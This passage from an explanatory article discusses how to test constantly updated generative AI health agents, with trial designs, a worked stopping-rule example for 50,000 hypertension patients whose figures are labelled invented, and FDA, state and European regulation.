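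The simplest solution is to freeze the agent for the length of the trial. A team can do this if it runs an open model on its own computers, but participants may then miss safety improvements, and by the end the results will apply to an old product. Another option is to let the agent change and test the service as a whole. The comparison with the control group is still fair, because both groups are studied over the same period. But the result is an average over several versions, so good results from one version can hide harm from another.

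A company can test an update through a staged release, giving it to a random half of users while the rest stay on the old version for a while. In a related design, the stepped-wedge trial, clinics get the agent one after another in random order until all of them have it. This suits a health service that can't train every clinic at once. It works less well when the model keeps changing, because by the time the newest version arrives, few clinics are left without the agent for comparison. A small permanent comparison group avoids this problem but withholds the agent from some people for longer.

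Before users get a new version, developers can run it on a fixed set of conversations. They should repeat each one several times, because the replies vary, and include long conversations, where safeguards have been weaker. They can also use "shadow deployment", in which the new version answers real messages but users don't see its replies. Clinicians can then read a sample of those replies. These checks are quick and may catch a dangerous reply, but they can't detect changes in users' behavior over the following months.

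Each update makes rare harms harder to measure because it splits the data among more versions. If a service uses four versions in a year, for three months each, each version will have about a quarter of the year's events, and the uncertainty about its effect will be about twice as large as if one version had been used all year.

### A worked example for 50,000 people

Suppose a health service wants to offer 50,000 people with high blood pressure a generative agent that answers their questions and encourages them to take their tablets. (The figures are invented.) It randomly assigns 25,000 people to the agent and sends the other 25,000 plain reminders. If the results are good, the second group will get the agent after a year.

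The primary outcome is blood pressure at 12 months, which nurses measure in 2,000 randomly chosen people from each group. If readings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the service has nearly a 90% chance of detecting a two-point difference between the groups. The service also asks people how they feel about the agent, but doesn't treat their answers as evidence that the agent works.

The service names two harms to watch for, each the opposite of what it aims to achieve. One is going at least 30 days without medicine, which might happen if the agent's sympathy about side effects led someone to stop taking their tablets. The other is an emergency admission for a heart attack or stroke, which might happen if someone ignored a warning sign because they believed the agent was watching over them. Pharmacy and hospital records show both, even for people who have stopped using the agent.

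An independent committee compares the groups every three months and pauses the agent if admissions in the agent group exceed those in the comparison group by more than two standard errors. For uncommon events, the standard error of the difference is roughly the square root of the sum of the two counts. If 125 people in the comparison group have had an admission after three months, the committee pauses the agent if at least 159 in the agent group have.

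Gaps in medicine are much more common, so with this many people even a trivial increase could pass that test. The committee therefore pauses the agent over gaps only if at least 10% more people have had one, for example 1,375 compared with 1,250.

If 2% of the comparison group are admitted over the year, the rule for admissions would work roughly as follows. The figures in each column are for that review alone.

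| True effect of the agent on admissions | Chance of a pause at 3 months | Chance of a pause at 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 2% |
| 10% more | 11% | 32% |
| 20% more | 31% | 84% |
| 50% more | 94% | over 99% |

Over all four reviews, a harmless agent would have about a 6% chance of being paused because of admissions. A stricter threshold would reduce that risk but miss more real harm. Even with 50,000 people, the committee would probably miss a 10% increase in admissions, or 50 extra in the year.

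Some failures are serious enough to act on without statistical evidence. If the agent tells someone with crushing chest pain to lie down and rest, the service should pause it that day. Clinicians should also read the recent conversations of anyone who has a heart attack or stroke, which would mean about 500 sets of transcripts over the year.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model after six months. The service moves a random 12,500 of the agent's users to the new version and keeps the other 12,500 on the old one for three months. It would expect about 62 admissions in each half. By the same rule, it would pause the new version at about 87 admissions, roughly 40% more than the old one. The service would catch a very large increase but could easily miss a moderate one. If the supplier has already switched off the old model, the service can compare the new one only with plain reminders.

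### What regulators ask for

Regulators don't generally require a test like this. In November 2025, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them a generative product for a mental health condition. By September 2026 the list had grown to 1,614, still with no such product, according to Moen (2026), in *Is AI Therapy FDA Approved?*

The advisory committee considered a hypothetical agent that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who were not in therapy. Much as the text-message trials suggest, the committee advised long trials run by independent investigators, participants who resemble real users, and monitoring for adverse events after release. It also wanted to know how often an agent misses a safety problem. Members thought the agent would be riskier if sold without a prescription, and riskiest if allowed to diagnose and treat several conditions by itself.

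Speakers at the meeting disagreed about who should keep testing a changing agent. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, thought it nearly impossible to evaluate constantly changing systems, especially with the FDA's limited resources. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the work on Therabot, said developers should do the testing and the FDA should audit their methods. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted companies to let independent researchers run their own tests. Independent testing would be a useful addition to Jacobson's proposal, since a company has an interest in passing its own tests.

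In January 2026, the FDA began taking applications for a pilot in which clinicians can use devices it hasn't yet authorised, including some for depression or anxiety, while the makers collect data. According to the FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot*, companies can ask the agency not to enforce certain rules, which might include those on informed consent and ethics review. The agency may ask for performance goals, a statistical plan and regular reports, for example every six months. Its list of useful information does not mention a randomised comparison group. The agency announced the first participant in July (FDA, 2026).

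In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices in general. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an approach based partly on how doctors qualify. A device would first take standard tests of knowledge and safety. The maker would then confirm the results with patients' data, in a live clinic or, for some devices, in a clinical trial. After release, the maker might repeat the tests and have clinicians review samples of the device's output. The FDA is also considering wider use of "predetermined change control plans", in which a company describes expected updates in advance and can then make them without a new application.

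The paper also discusses whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz, who advises companies on device regulation, says the FDA has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. She adds that the monitoring might require new legal powers. The trade could be a good one, but only if the monitoring includes a comparison group, since reading samples of messages would not have revealed safetxt's extra infections.

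None of this is binding yet. The FDA's page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

American states have moved faster, mostly by restricting what chatbots do. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work, but not to make treatment decisions or to communicate with clients as a therapist would. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. California has required a similar crisis procedure since January 2026, with extra protection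 for children, and from July 2027 companies must report each year on their crisis referrals. As passed, none of these laws requires a company to show that its product improves anyone's health or to compare its users with people who don't use it.

In Britain and the European Union, software intended to treat an illness generally counts as a medical device, so its maker must have clinical evidence and report serious incidents. The evidence need not come from a randomised trial. The EU's AI Act also requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems, including many used in healthcare. Olisaeloka and colleagues say British guidance on digital mental health tools sets standards for reporting adverse events, but needs adapting for agents that act without a clinician.

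### Chatbots that nobody sells as treatment

All these device rules depend heavily on what a product's maker intends it to do. The chair of the FDA's committee opened the meeting by excluding "broadly available generative AI tools", which account for much of the public's use. A small company that sells an agent for depression may therefore need years of evidence, while a general-purpose chatbot can have the same conversation with far more people without needing any.

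Speakers disagreed about which products to regulate as medical devices. Sneha Dave, who runs a charity for young patients, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions this way. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash, argued that such products are low-risk and that existing rules already cover the main dangers. Zuckerman said that the categories overlap, because a user with a mild problem can quickly end up in a crisis. She is right that this can happen, but a rule that treated every chatbot as a device could lead companies to block health questions, including the many that chatbots answer well.

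A more practical rule would apply once a company knows that many people are asking its chatbot for help with their health. It could require the company to test major updates on a random share of users and publish what happens to them. Technology companies already compare versions of their products this way, often to see which one people use more. Companies could also ask volunteers about sleep, mood and contact with friends, and let independent researchers link the answers to health records with the volunteers' consent.

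A company can compare two versions of its chatbot, but it can't easily compare using a chatbot with using none, because people without access to its chatbot can open a competitor's. Studies that pay people to give up AI can help with that comparison, but only for people willing to stop.

### Does testing keep help from people who have none?

Many people with depression have no therapist and no prospect of getting one. If an agent could help them, each month of testing delays that help. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. Small companies told the FDA's committee that long and unpredictable reviews were already a heavy burden.

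Suppose a health service running a trial withheld an agent from 25,000 smokers, and the agent worked as well as txt2stop, the stop-smoking programme. About 1,200 people who would have quit would still be smoking six months later. But when the trial starts, nobody knows whether the agent will help, as txt2stop did, or do harm, as safetxt may have. If a programme did as much harm as the best estimate from the safetxt trial suggests, giving it to 50,000 young people at once would cause nearly 800 extra infections, and without a comparison group nobody would find out.

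Testing also need not delay access for everyone. A service that can't enrol all its patients at once has to choose who goes first, and choosing at random is fair and lets it measure the agent's effect. A service that can enrol all 50,000 of its patients at once could hold back 5,000 instead of 25,000. The margin of error on the estimated effect would be about two-thirds wider, but 20,000 fewer people would have to wait.

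People who are waiting don't have to go without help either, since they can have plain texts or a workbook, which did as well as the agent in the Limbic Care trial. Many will also use a general-purpose chatbot, whatever the researchers give them. That will make it harder to show that the new agent helps, but it also means they lose less by waiting than the objection implies.
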